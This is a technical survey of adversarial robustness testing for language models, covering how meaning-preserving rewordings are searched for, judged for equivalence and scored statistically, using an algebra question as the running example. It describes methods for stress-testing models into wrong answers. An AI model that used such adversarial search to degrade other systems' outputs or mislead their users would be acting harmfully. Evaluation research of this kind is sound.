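# Finding the edge of a language model's behaviour with meaning-preserving adversarial inputs

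## What the test measures and why text has no natural unit of distance

A language model's response can depend on the wording of an input as well as on its meaning. To test for this dependence, researchers change an input in ways that keep its meaning and check whether some property of the response, such as whether the answer is correct, changes too. The model under test is the *target model*. The property is the *behaviour*, with b(x) = 1 if the response to input x has the property and b(x) = 0 if it does not. A changed version of x is a *perturbation*, x′, and it is adversarial if someone deliberately searched for a version that changes the behaviour. The search is for an *edge*, a pair of close inputs, only one of which produces the behaviour.

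*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method of searching for rewordings that draw false answers, compares the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", whose answer is 12, with two others. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" is a faithful rewording, so the answer is still 12. "What is the value of p in 24 = 3p?" differs from the original by only one character, but its answer is 8. If a model answers 12 to the original and 10 to the rewording, it has made a mistake that the wording may explain. Answering 12 to the original and 8 to the near-copy is correct, so a test that counted that change as a failure would be wrong.

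### The budget in images

This kind of test began with image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label. For a classifier f, an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, keeping every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1 so that it remained a valid image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. People could hardly tell them from the originals, but the network AlexNet labelled every altered image in their published sample an ostrich.

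Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed the size of the change in advance. No pixel may move by more than a number ε:

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, taken over all pixels i.

This is a *perturbation budget*, a rule for how far x′ may depart from x, and the set of perturbations within it is the *neighbourhood* of x. They based the number on the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards all differences below 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than that. In their best-known example, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in such an image, and GoogLeNet's classification changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%.

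Such a small budget is enough because the changes to individual pixels add up. If each of n pixels moves by ε in the direction that most increases the model's error, and the weights of a linear model have average size m, the output shifts by about εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel has changed visibly. A short prompt has only a dozen or so words, and a word can't be moved by 0.007 the way a pixel can.

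Even in images, ε never measured meaning. Szegedy and colleagues separately assumed that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed ε = 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, reasoning that these images are practically black and white and people can still read them after such a change. ε can stand in for a measure of meaning because, in more or less any picture, changes below a certain size do not matter to human viewers. Text would need a similar threshold.

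### Counting changes in text

Text does not seem to have a natural unit of distance. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, so text has no clear analogue of an invisible change. The obvious substitutes are edit distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, and word overlap, but both put the running example in the wrong order.

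| Question | Right answer | Character edits from the original | Shared with the original's ten words and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 = 2p (original) | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| "If doubling…" (rewording) | 12 | more than 20 | 8 |
| 24 = 3p (near-copy) | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Choosing a better ε will not fix this. The smallest edit budget that allows any change is one character, and that already allows 24 = 3p. A budget large enough to allow the rewording also allows the near-copy and many questions about other equations. Word overlap has the same problem to a lesser degree.

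Word overlap also fails as a measure of closeness when only the word order changes. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but mean different things. In ordinary data, overlap is usually a fair guide. Among question pairs with identical words in a large collection from the website Quora, about 80% were paraphrases. After training on that collection, BERT, a language model of the time, scored over 90% at recognising paraphrases in it, but 33% on pairs that Zhang and colleagues had built by scrambling words. Adding scrambled pairs to the training data raised the second score to 85%. The exceptions matter more than the average in an adversarial search, because a search that rewards changed answers will drift towards pairs where the measure of closeness is wrong.

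Turning words into vectors (*embeddings*) gives a numerical distance in which to draw an ε-ball, but that distance is a poor measure of change in meaning. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) argues that much of language processing had borrowed this standard of robustness from image research, and that the field still lacked one suited to language. Nearly all points in an ε-ball around a word's vector correspond to no word, so a model can fail the test because of an input that no text could produce. Embeddings also tend to place words near each other when they occur in similar contexts, which can make "good" and "bad" neighbours. And swapping words one at a time can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice" but never into "an enjoyable thriller". When La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested networks trained to withstand ε-bounded changes on negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm,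 the networks mostly did no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes worse.

Their replacement, *semantic robustness*, uses a linguistic rule instead of a distance. The rule generates a set of texts from x, and the model is robust to the rule if its average performance on those texts falls below its original performance by no more than a small tolerance. The rule may even reverse the meaning. "The movie was not good" is a proper test of a sentiment classifier if the tester knows that the right label has flipped, and by the same reasoning 24 = 3p would be a proper test of algebra if the scorer expected 8. This notion of competence is sensible but demanding, because someone has to know the right answer to every generated text. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska assign that job to an idealised oracle that never errs. Keeping the meaning fixed avoids this problem because the original answer carries over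 to each rewording, but someone then has to establish that the meaning did stay fixed.

Their experiments used small networks, and models have changed greatly since, but the difficulty with distance remains. Many later tests use *semantic similarity*, a graded score S(x, x′) of closeness in meaning, often computed from embeddings of whole sentences. Liang and colleagues object that such a measure would count 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p as similar. They are similar, since both are short questions about the value of p in an equation, but the test needs *semantic equivalence*, a yes-or-no relation that holds when two texts mean the same thing. Liang and colleagues explain this as each text entailing the other.

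### The search as a constrained problem

With equivalence in place of distance, the problem takes the following general form. Given an input x, find x′ such that

b(x′) ≠ b(x), subject to: x′ means the same as x, and x′ is natural language.

Morris and colleagues define the problem more generally, as a goal and a list of yes-or-no constraints. These may concern meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, or whether a reader would suspect tampering, and the choice depends on the purpose. For example, someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, but readers of a pirated document may not care about it. Liang and colleagues write the image and text problems side by side, each with a bound on distance and a requirement that the input be valid, then replace the text distance with a test of equivalence.

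Each constraint excludes a different kind of uninformative success. If the tester puts "Respond falsely:" in front of the algebra question, a wrong answer shows only that the model follows instructions, so the constraint on meaning excludes this case. If the tester scatters stray symbols through the question, a reader may still understand it, but few users would write it that way, so the constraint on language excludes it. *HARDEN* (2026), a method for making evaluation questions harder while keeping their answers, treats correctness, realism and validity as separate constraints and does not rely only on similarity.

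Preserving an input's meaning does not always preserve its correct answer, and vice versa. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Conversely, "How many months are there in a year?" has the same answer as 24 = 2p but is a different question. Practical tests therefore tend to check both meaning and answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, count a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer alone and removes no information needed to reach it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) requires the original numbers and the correct answer to stay the same, and uses a language model as a further check on meaning. That requirement rules out 24 = 3p, but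 if applied literally to digits, it would also reject the faithful rewording, which replaces the 2 with "doubling".

The *equivalence judge* is the model, rule or person that applies the constraint in practice. The search explores only the inputs that the judge accepts, which may not exactly match the set of inputs with the same meaning as the original.

### Whether the behaviour can fail, and how often it does

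Testing whether a model is "robust to rewording" can mean asking whether the neighbourhood contains *any* x′ with b(x′) ≠ b(x), or asking *what share* of the inputs in it change the behaviour. A single example is enough to answer yes to the first question. The second can't be answered until someone specifies how to draw the inputs, because the share depends on the distribution, which might be rewordings typed by students or ones produced by a particular model.

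Searched-for distortions and random noise can give very different results. Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits by a searched-for distortion of about 0.06 per pixel, and the networks' accuracy on them was 0%. With random noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. They describe adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

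In language models, too, a steady average can hide many individual changes. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on benchmark questions using 12 differently worded instruction templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across the templates. Yet when people checked its answers to 50 of those questions, the answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates for only 86% of them. Over six benchmarks and two models the figure was 73%, so on roughly a quarter of the questions at least one template changed the outcome. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making meaning-preserving edits, reports a similar pattern. One type of edit, involving easily confused words, changed about fifty answers on each model, but some changed from wrong to right and others from right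 to wrong, so net accuracy stayed almost the same.

Average results should therefore not be read as worst-case results. Romanou and colleagues found that for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, the most harmful type of paraphrase they tested lowered accuracy by 0.38 percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drop was 5.66 points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models to choose which of two things to deal with first, such as a watercolour or a dog left out in the rain. Across 262 prompts and four models, paraphrases that two judges had accepted produced no statistically reliable shift. The paper notes that this does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect, and the experiment did not include a search for rewordings that do have one.

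### Three explanations of a changed answer

Suppose a search finds an x′ to which the model answers 10, when it answered 12 to the original question. The model may be *brittle*, meaning that its answer depends on wording that should make no difference. The *meaning may have changed*, so that x′ asks something else or is ambiguous. Or the output may have *varied by chance*, and the model would also have answered 10 to the original question on another attempt.

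All of these assume that the answer really changed, but sometimes only the score did. Hua and colleagues measured how much Gemma-2's accuracy on the science questions varied across the 12 templates. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under a rigid automatic scoring method but half a point when a language model marked the answers, so much of the apparent brittleness came from the rigid scoring.

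Successful attacks often work by changing the meaning of the text, at least where the constraint on meaning is loose. Morris and colleagues examined two well-known methods that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier errs. One turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's verdict on the film went from positive to negative, which seems reasonable given the new wording. On a scale of 1 to 5, human raters scored how far they agreed that the changes preserved meaning. The two methods averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed. Stricter constraints on meaning and grammar, set with the help of human judgments, cut one method's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

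A language model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were repeated at this setting, the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o mini was about 0.24. With perturbed prompts it rose to 0.57, so a good part of the variation did not depend on changes in wording. Distinct outputs can contain the same answer, so these figures overstate the problem for a question like 24 = 2p. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 34% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced to repeated sampling from the same model, and only 4% to the prompt.

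With only one response per input, a tester cannot tell whether a failure is due to chance or to the wording. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into differences in difficulty between questions and differences between wordings of the same question. The second part was roughly half the total for most of the open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because they ran each input once, they treat these figures as upper bounds on the effect of wording. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a more compute-intensive design, in which researchers took the 45 strongest failure-producing prompts from each of nine experiments, reworded every prompt 20 times and sampled each rewording 100 times. The failure rates fell only slightly under rewording, and with that many samples, failures that persist are unlikely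 to be due to chance.

A tester can attribute a changed answer to brittleness only with good reason to reject the other explanations, so the method is only as good as its ability to separate them. The search makes this harder because it tries many candidates and keeps those that change the answer. A candidate can also change the answer because the judge wrongly accepted a question with a different meaning, or because the model made a one-off error. A long search collects such cases along with the genuine ones.

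## Defining the behaviour, its edge and the score

Before searching for rewordings that change a behaviour, a tester needs a way to score the behaviour consistently. "Answers algebra questions correctly" is too vague. If the model replies to 24 = 2p with "12.0", reaches 12 by a mistaken route, or says it can't tell, the tester has to decide whether b(x) is 1 or 0. These decisions affect how many rewordings count as failures, so the tester should make them before seeing any results.

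### From a description to a score

Behaviours are easiest to score when a short program can check them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tests, among other things, whether models follow instructions such as including the words "horizon" and "fountain" or writing between 80 and 120 words. The same software writes the instruction into the prompt and checks the response, so the prompt and the score always use the same version of the rule.

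Other behaviours take more work to score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) convert numerical answers to a standard form, so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as the same answer. For factual questions, they use four language models as graders, and each grader labels an answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". They accept a label only if at least three graders agree on it, including the two they consider strongest.

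The "not attempted" label can reverse the conclusion. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 1.1% of the original questions correctly, and 2.4% correctly in at least one wording. For 47% of the questions, different wordings received different labels, and nearly all of these conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. The model is therefore very stable if the behaviour is "answers correctly", because it is almost always wrong, but very unstable if the behaviour is "attempts an answer".

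*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that when a language model does the grading, its scores are sensitive to how the grading instructions are phrased, for example in how the prompt describes the grader's role. The grading prompt should therefore stay fixed throughout a test. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), different prompts measure the same thing only if the task or rubric, the benchmark content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method all stay constant. If a tester rewords 24 = 2p and also asks for a one-word reply, they won't know which change caused a failure.

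### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

The tester also needs to write down whether each change of input should change the behaviour. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, divide changes into *controls*, which should not change the response, and *targets*, which should. When they asked models for advice on patients' risk of heart disease, changing a patient's name was a control, and raising the patient's cholesterol enough to call for different treatment was a target. In the algebra example, the "doubling" rewording is a control and 24 = 3p is a target.

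A model that answers 12 to every question of this kind would pass every control, so the test also needs targets, where the response should change. Rauba and colleagues compute the share of controls on which the response changed (the false positive rate) and the share of targets on which it changed (the true positive rate). An ideal model would score 0 and 1. They combine the two rates into a single score, the area under a curve, which is 1 for a model that separates the two kinds of change perfectly and 0.5 for one that responds to both alike. They found 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.56 for Phi-3 mini and 0.43 for a small model called MagicPrompt. All three are small, old models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model's responses can change a good deal for the wrong reasons.

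Their true positive rate only requires the response to change. For 24 = 3p, the tester can also require the new answer to be 8, which is known to be correct, because a switch from 12 to 10 is still a mistake. Fixing the list of controls in advance also helps, because a tester who sees a rewording fail may be tempted to decide afterwards that it was ambiguous, or to overlook an ambiguity because the failure is interesting.

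### Three definitions of the edge

So far b(x) has been either 1 or 0. When a model samples its responses, b(x) can be 1 for one response and 0 for another, so p(x), the probability that a response to x shows the behaviour, is more accurate. Researchers have defined the edge in at least three ways, which treat p(x) differently.

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) defines a frontier as a set of pairs of similar inputs, where the system behaves correctly on one input and wrongly on the other. Its tool, DeepJanus, represents a handwritten digit as a set of curves and changes the digit by moving their control points. It scores each image by a margin, the classifier's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any other. If the product of a pair's margins is negative, the classifier gets one image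 right and the other wrong, so the pair lies across the frontier. The tool then favours pairs whose members are close together and which differ from the pairs it has already found.

Riccio and Tonella compared a good digit classifier, with 99.1% accuracy, to a poor one with 84.3%. They took 90 misclassified frontier images from each and asked people to identify the digits. People recognised 82 of the images that had fooled the poor classifier and, with less confidence, 69 of those that had fooled the good one. So the good classifier tended to fail on harder images, though most were still legible. The contrast was sharper for a simulated self-driving car. Only 1 of 142 frontier roads for the well-trained version had bends gentle enough to meet American highway guidelines, compared with 56 of 229 for the poorly trained one.

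The failing input in each pair must therefore also be one that the system ought to handle. Riccio and Tonella call the set of such inputs the validity domain. They also measured the frontier's distance from a standard example of the digit, which averaged 10.60 for the good classifier and 10.33 for the poor one. That measure needs a unit of distance, which text lacks, but the pairs can still be used for text if a judge of equivalence replaces the distance.

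**An input that succeeds about half the time.** Wang and colleagues propose a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, in which an item is on a model's boundary if the model passes it with probability near 0.5 when sampling its responses at random. They justify this with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty β:

Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

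The probability p is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty. One attempt gives p(1 − p) of information about ability, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Items on the boundary are therefore the most useful for comparing models.

Wang and colleagues find such items by running each candidate up to 40 times and accepting it if the pass rate is between about 0.4 and 0.6. With 40 attempts, the standard error at p = 0.5 is √(0.25/40) ≈ 0.079, so the measurement is fairly rough. An item with a true pass rate of 70% would land in the accepted range roughly one time in nine. When they later fitted the Rasch formula to nine models' results, the average predicted pass rate on a model's own boundary items ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the model and the type of task. Some of the gap between these predictions and the accepted range comes from the formula, which gives an item the same difficulty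 for every model.

A boundary item in this sense is hard, but not necessarily brittle. Wang and colleagues make their items by adding up to three extra demands to a request, such as a keyword and a word limit, which changes what the request asks for. To test wording with such items, the tester would also have to require that the model nearly always succeeds on the original question, and that the rewording, with a success rate of 0.5, means the same thing.

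**The share of a neighbourhood that fails** is one minus the average of p(x′) over all admitted rewordings, weighted by how likely each is to occur. If the weights match how users write, this is the failure rate they would see.

Suppose a model answers four equally likely wordings of the algebra question correctly with probabilities 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The wordings at 1 and 0 form the pair that shows the edge most clearly. The half-the-time definition picks out the wording at 0.5. The failing share is (0 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 40%. If developers fix only the wording at 0, raising it to 1, the clearest pair disappears and the failing share drops to 15%, but the model still fails half the time on the wording at 0.5.

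A pair is the most useful result for someone who wants to find and inspect a particular defect, and it is what an adversarial search usually returns. An input at exactly 0.5 may not exist, because text can't be varied continuously and p can jump from nearly 1 to nearly 0 when one word changes. Images can be varied continuously, so a classifier's confidence has to cross the halfway point somewhere between two images on opposite sides of it. The failing share always exists, but it can be reassuringly low even when one common wording fails every time.

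### What happens to accuracy across wordings

Faghih and colleagues measured the failing share and several related quantities on questions from four benchmarks: 1,129 from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 152 from MATH-500 (competition mathematics). They tested 13 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1, all released in 2025 or earlier.

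They produced and filtered the rewordings in three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone".
2. A filter removed any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, relative to the shorter of the two texts.
3. GPT-4.1 mini checked whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked whether the two questions entailed each other.

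About eight paraphrases per GSM8K question passed the filter. Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The filter's second stage would discard "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" because it contains at least 80% of the words in the original algebra question. The study's neighbourhood therefore consists of noticeably different wordings and excludes any failures on closer ones.

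The researchers collected one response to each wording of each question. They measured how often the model was right on the original wording, on average over all wordings, on at least one wording, and on every wording. If b_ij is the score for wording j of question i, the last three measures are the mean, maximum and minimum of b_ij over wordings, averaged over questions. GPT-4.1's results, in per cent, were as follows.

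| Correct | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| On average over wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| On at least one wording | 49.2 | 85.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| On every wording | 25.0 | 58.5 | 70.0 or 87.2 | 84.6 or 88.1 |

The paper gives two different values for the every-wording score on each mathematical benchmark. For GSM8K, the lower value fits the paper's other results better. If GPT-4.1 had been right on every wording of 87.2% of questions (the higher value) and on at least one wording of 96.5%, only 9.3% of questions would have had mixed results. Even if all of those had split evenly between right and wrong, the most common label would have covered 95.4% of wordings on average, but the paper reports 94.7%.

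Average accuracy moved by 0 to 5 percentage points from the original wording for most models and benchmarks, and by at most 7.3 for any of them. Results on individual questions were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues found that the label on the original wording differed from the majority label across wordings on up to 23% of questions, and that up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting labels. The 47% figure is for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K and may be an underestimate, because other figures in the paper for the same model and benchmark imply about 65%.

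On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's gains and losses largely cancelled out. Of the questions it got right in the original wording, 5.8% were no longer right by majority vote, while 13.5% of those it had not got right became right. Because the model started with many more right answers than wrong ones, these rates amount to losing 4.4% of all questions and gaining 3.2%, a net drop of 1.2 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gains and losses were equal, so accuracy stayed at 16.9% even though the label changed on 23% of questions.

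Larger models were generally more stable, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's every-wording score on TruthfulQA rose from 44.1% to 69.8%, while its score on the original wording rose from 65.2% to 81.8%. The comparison is not exact, because the results cover 388 questions without reasoning and 275 with it.

The at-least-one and every-wording scores both depend on the number of wordings. If a model has an independent 95% chance of answering each of nine wordings correctly, it will get all nine right only 63% of the time (0.95⁹), and less often with more wordings. Two studies can't be compared on the every-wording score unless they use similar numbers of wordings. A few bad paraphrases also lower this score sharply, since one is enough to make the model fail a question.

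Faghih and colleagues interpret the at-least-one score as a measure of knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve, arguing that a correct free-form answer is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. That is reasonable for a question with thousands of possible answers, but less so when only a few are plausible and the model gets nine attempts. They also asked seven models to paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six gave more correct answers, but several also gave many more wrong ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer much less often. At least part of the improvement may come from guessing more often.

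### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and assumed that this removed random variation. It removes most of it, but the drift in GPT-4o mini's outputs at temperature 0 showed that identical prompts can still get different responses. Differences in wording may therefore not be the cause of some of the conflicting labels.

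Greedy decoding also shows only which answer is most likely, not by how much. If the answer depends on a single token and the right answer has only one serious competitor, a rewording that lowers the right answer's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 will flip the greedy response. A rewording that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 will not, although its effect is four times as large. Greedy decoding is a sensible choice if users will also get greedy responses. If they will get sampled ones, the tester should estimate p(x) by repeatedly sampling responses to each input.

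Repeated samples also add a third part to the split of variance that Romanou and colleagues used:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of a question + variance between runs of the same wording.

The last part is the average of p(1 − p). If every wording of a question succeeds with probability 0.9, wording has no effect, but single responses still have a variance of 0.09. The two-part split would count that variance as an effect of wording.

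*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates variation between seeds from variation between wordings. It queries each model 10 times on one standard wording, changing only the random seed, then once on each of 30 wordings at temperature 0, and compares the standard deviations of the two sets of responses. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two usable responses remain, the paper records the variation between seeds as undefined, because a score of zero would make constant refusal look like perfect stability.

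The share of variation due to chance depends on the behaviour. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, the study mentioned earlier, reports that repeated sampling accounted for far more of the variance in the number of ideas than the prompt did. But for the originality of the ideas, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance and repeated sampling for 11%. So a tester can't reuse an estimate of noise from a different score, even for the same models and prompts.

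Repeated sampling on one wording cannot replace testing several wordings. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) points out that models may give very different distributions of answers to equivalent prompts, so getting the same answer every time to one wording does not rule out uncertainty about the question. Sampling across paraphrases gave a better match between the models' uncertainty and their accuracy.

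Rauba and colleagues turn the comparison of two inputs into a formal test. The null hypothesis is that the responses to x and x′ come from the same distribution. The test works as follows:

1. Sample k responses to x and k responses to x′.
2. Measure how similar the responses to x are to each other, and how similar they are to the responses to x′, using embeddings.
3. Calculate a number T for how much these two sets of similarities differ.
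4. Pool all 2k responses, divide them at random into two groups of k, and calculate T again. Repeat this B times.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of random divisions with a T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

If changing the input had no effect, the real division into two groups is no different from a random one, so its T should not be unusual among the T values from shuffled groups. Shuffling reuses existing responses, so it needs no further calls to the model.

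In one demonstration, Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a medical question. GPT-4's responses did not change significantly for any of four medical roles, but they did for two of four unrelated ones, including a comedian. Gemma-2-9B's pattern was the wrong way round, with significant changes for three of the medical roles and none of the unrelated ones. A non-significant result does not prove that the two distributions are the same, since there may have been too few samples to detect a difference. The test also misses any difference that the embeddings don't capture. "The value of p is 12" and "The value of p is 10" are likely to have very similar embeddings, so this version of the test could miss a change in the value of p, the only difference that matters for the algebra question.

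When the behaviour already has a score, the tester can shuffle the scores instead. Suppose the model answers the original correctly 9 times out of 10 and the rewording 6 times out of 10. The 5 failures can be distributed among the 20 responses in 15,504 ways, and in 2,352 of these, at least 4 fall on the rewording. If the rewording had no effect, a drop at least this large would therefore occur with probability 2,352/15,504, or about 0.15, which is the one-sided p-value.

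### Choosing the worst of many noisy scores

Testing many rewordings makes chance failures much more likely to turn up. Suppose that a model answers the algebra question correctly with probability 0.9 whatever the wording, and that a tester samples it 10 times on each of 30 rewordings. For any one rewording, the probability of 6 or fewer correct answers is

P(X ≤ 6) = 1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) ≈ 0.013,

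where the numbers in brackets are the probabilities of 10, 9, 8 and 7 correct answers. The probability that at least one of the 30 rewordings scores that badly is

1 − (1 − 0.013)³⁰ ≈ 0.32.

About a third of the time, the tester will find a rewording that appears to cut the success rate from 90% to 60% or less, even though the wording has no effect. In 89% of such tests, the worst rewording will get 7 or fewer correct answers. With 300 rewordings, the chance of finding at least one with 6 or fewer rises to 98%.

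One solution is to require stronger evidence before counting a rewording as a failure. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For an overall error rate of 5% and 30 rewordings, each p-value would have to be below 0.05/30 ≈ 0.0017. In the example, a rewording would then count as a failure only if it got 5 or fewer correct answers out of 10. This makes real failures harder to detect. A rewording that lowers the true success rate to 0.6 will score 5 or less only 37% of the time. Rauba and colleagues note that testers can make up for this by taking more samples, but then they have to take more for every rewording, including the many that are of no interest.

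It usually takes fewer calls to use the first round only to choose a candidate, and then test that candidate again on fresh samples. The tester might sample the lowest-scoring rewording another 40 times. The chance of 30 or fewer correct answers is only 0.5% if the rewording's true success rate is still 0.9, but 98% if it is 0.6. This adds 40 calls to the original 300, and needs no correction for the other 29 rewordings because the second round tests only one. However, the second round can't recover a real failure that the first round missed, and a rewording with a true rate of 0.6 will still score 7 or more out of 10 in the first round in 38% of cases.

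The tester should report the success rate from the fresh samples alone. The first-round score is biased even when the failure is real, because the tester chose the rewording for its low score, which was probably partly bad luck. Adding the original 10 samples to the new 40 would bring back part of the bias.

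## Choosing a judge of whether two inputs mean the same

An equivalence judge can wrongly reject a faithful rewording, so the search misses any failure that rewording causes. It can also accept an input whose meaning has changed, which is a *false equivalence*.

The usual judges are embedding similarity, an entailment classifier, a language model following written instructions, and people. The table shows how each might treat two variants of "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?". The scores are invented for illustration, and the costs are rough estimates.

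| Judge | Output | "If doubling…" (should pass) | 24 = 3p (should fail) | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | a number, at most 1 | 0.86 | 0.97 | about a millisecond of computing |
| Two-way entailment | two probabilities, then yes or no | 0.93 and 0.90: yes | 0.06 and 0.05: no | a few milliseconds |
| Language model with a rubric | a score out of 100, or yes or no | 95: yes | 15: no | $0.0001 to $0.0014 |
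| Five human raters | an average on a scale of 1 to 4 | 3.8: yes | 1.2: no | $0.65 |

With these cosine scores, any threshold low enough to admit the rewording also admits 24 = 3p.

### Cosine similarity

A sentence-embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. The judge then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u and v:

S(x, x′) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

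where u · v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and the judge admits x′ if the score reaches the threshold τ. A model with 300 million parameters needs about 9 billion arithmetic operations for a 15-token question, which takes a graphics card around a millisecond. This makes cosine similarity attractive for a search with thousands of candidates.

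*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that what an embedding model counts as similar depends on what it learned to do. Many embedding models learned partly by predicting words or sentences from their surroundings. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) argues that this training is why they tend to place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together.

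Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took news items that an earlier attack had altered and replaced between 1 and 10 of the words the attack had changed with synonyms, antonyms or random words. They scored the results with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a standard embedding model of the period. The average similarity was almost as high for antonyms as for synonyms, and it usually stayed above about 0.80 even for random common words. Attacks at the time often set their similarity thresholds around 0.85 or lower. The scores for different kinds of swap overlapped so much that no threshold could separate the valid swaps from the rest.

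Embedding models have changed since 2022, but recent tests show that some still confuse changes in meaning with harmless rewording. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), one model gave a similarity score of 0.82 to two sentences that people had rated as almost perfect paraphrases, and 0.94 to a sentence and its negation. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared the effects of inserting harmless words and inserting negations, and found that some models did not distinguish between the two.

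Other changes in meaning may be harder to detect than negation. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) made small, controlled changes to English texts and checked whether embedding models placed a translation closer to the original than to the altered version. Across three collections of texts, the models detected negations most reliably. They did worse when the change swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its antonym, or replaced it with a more general word, such as "penguin" with "bird". These results are averages over many languages, so for English the ranking is more informative than the scores.

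Numbers are a particular problem for the algebra example. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With single-digit numbers, the average was 56% and the best model reached 62.5%. This task is harder than noticing that 2p has become 3p, because it requires comparing sizes, but the results suggest that these embeddings carry little usable information about numbers.

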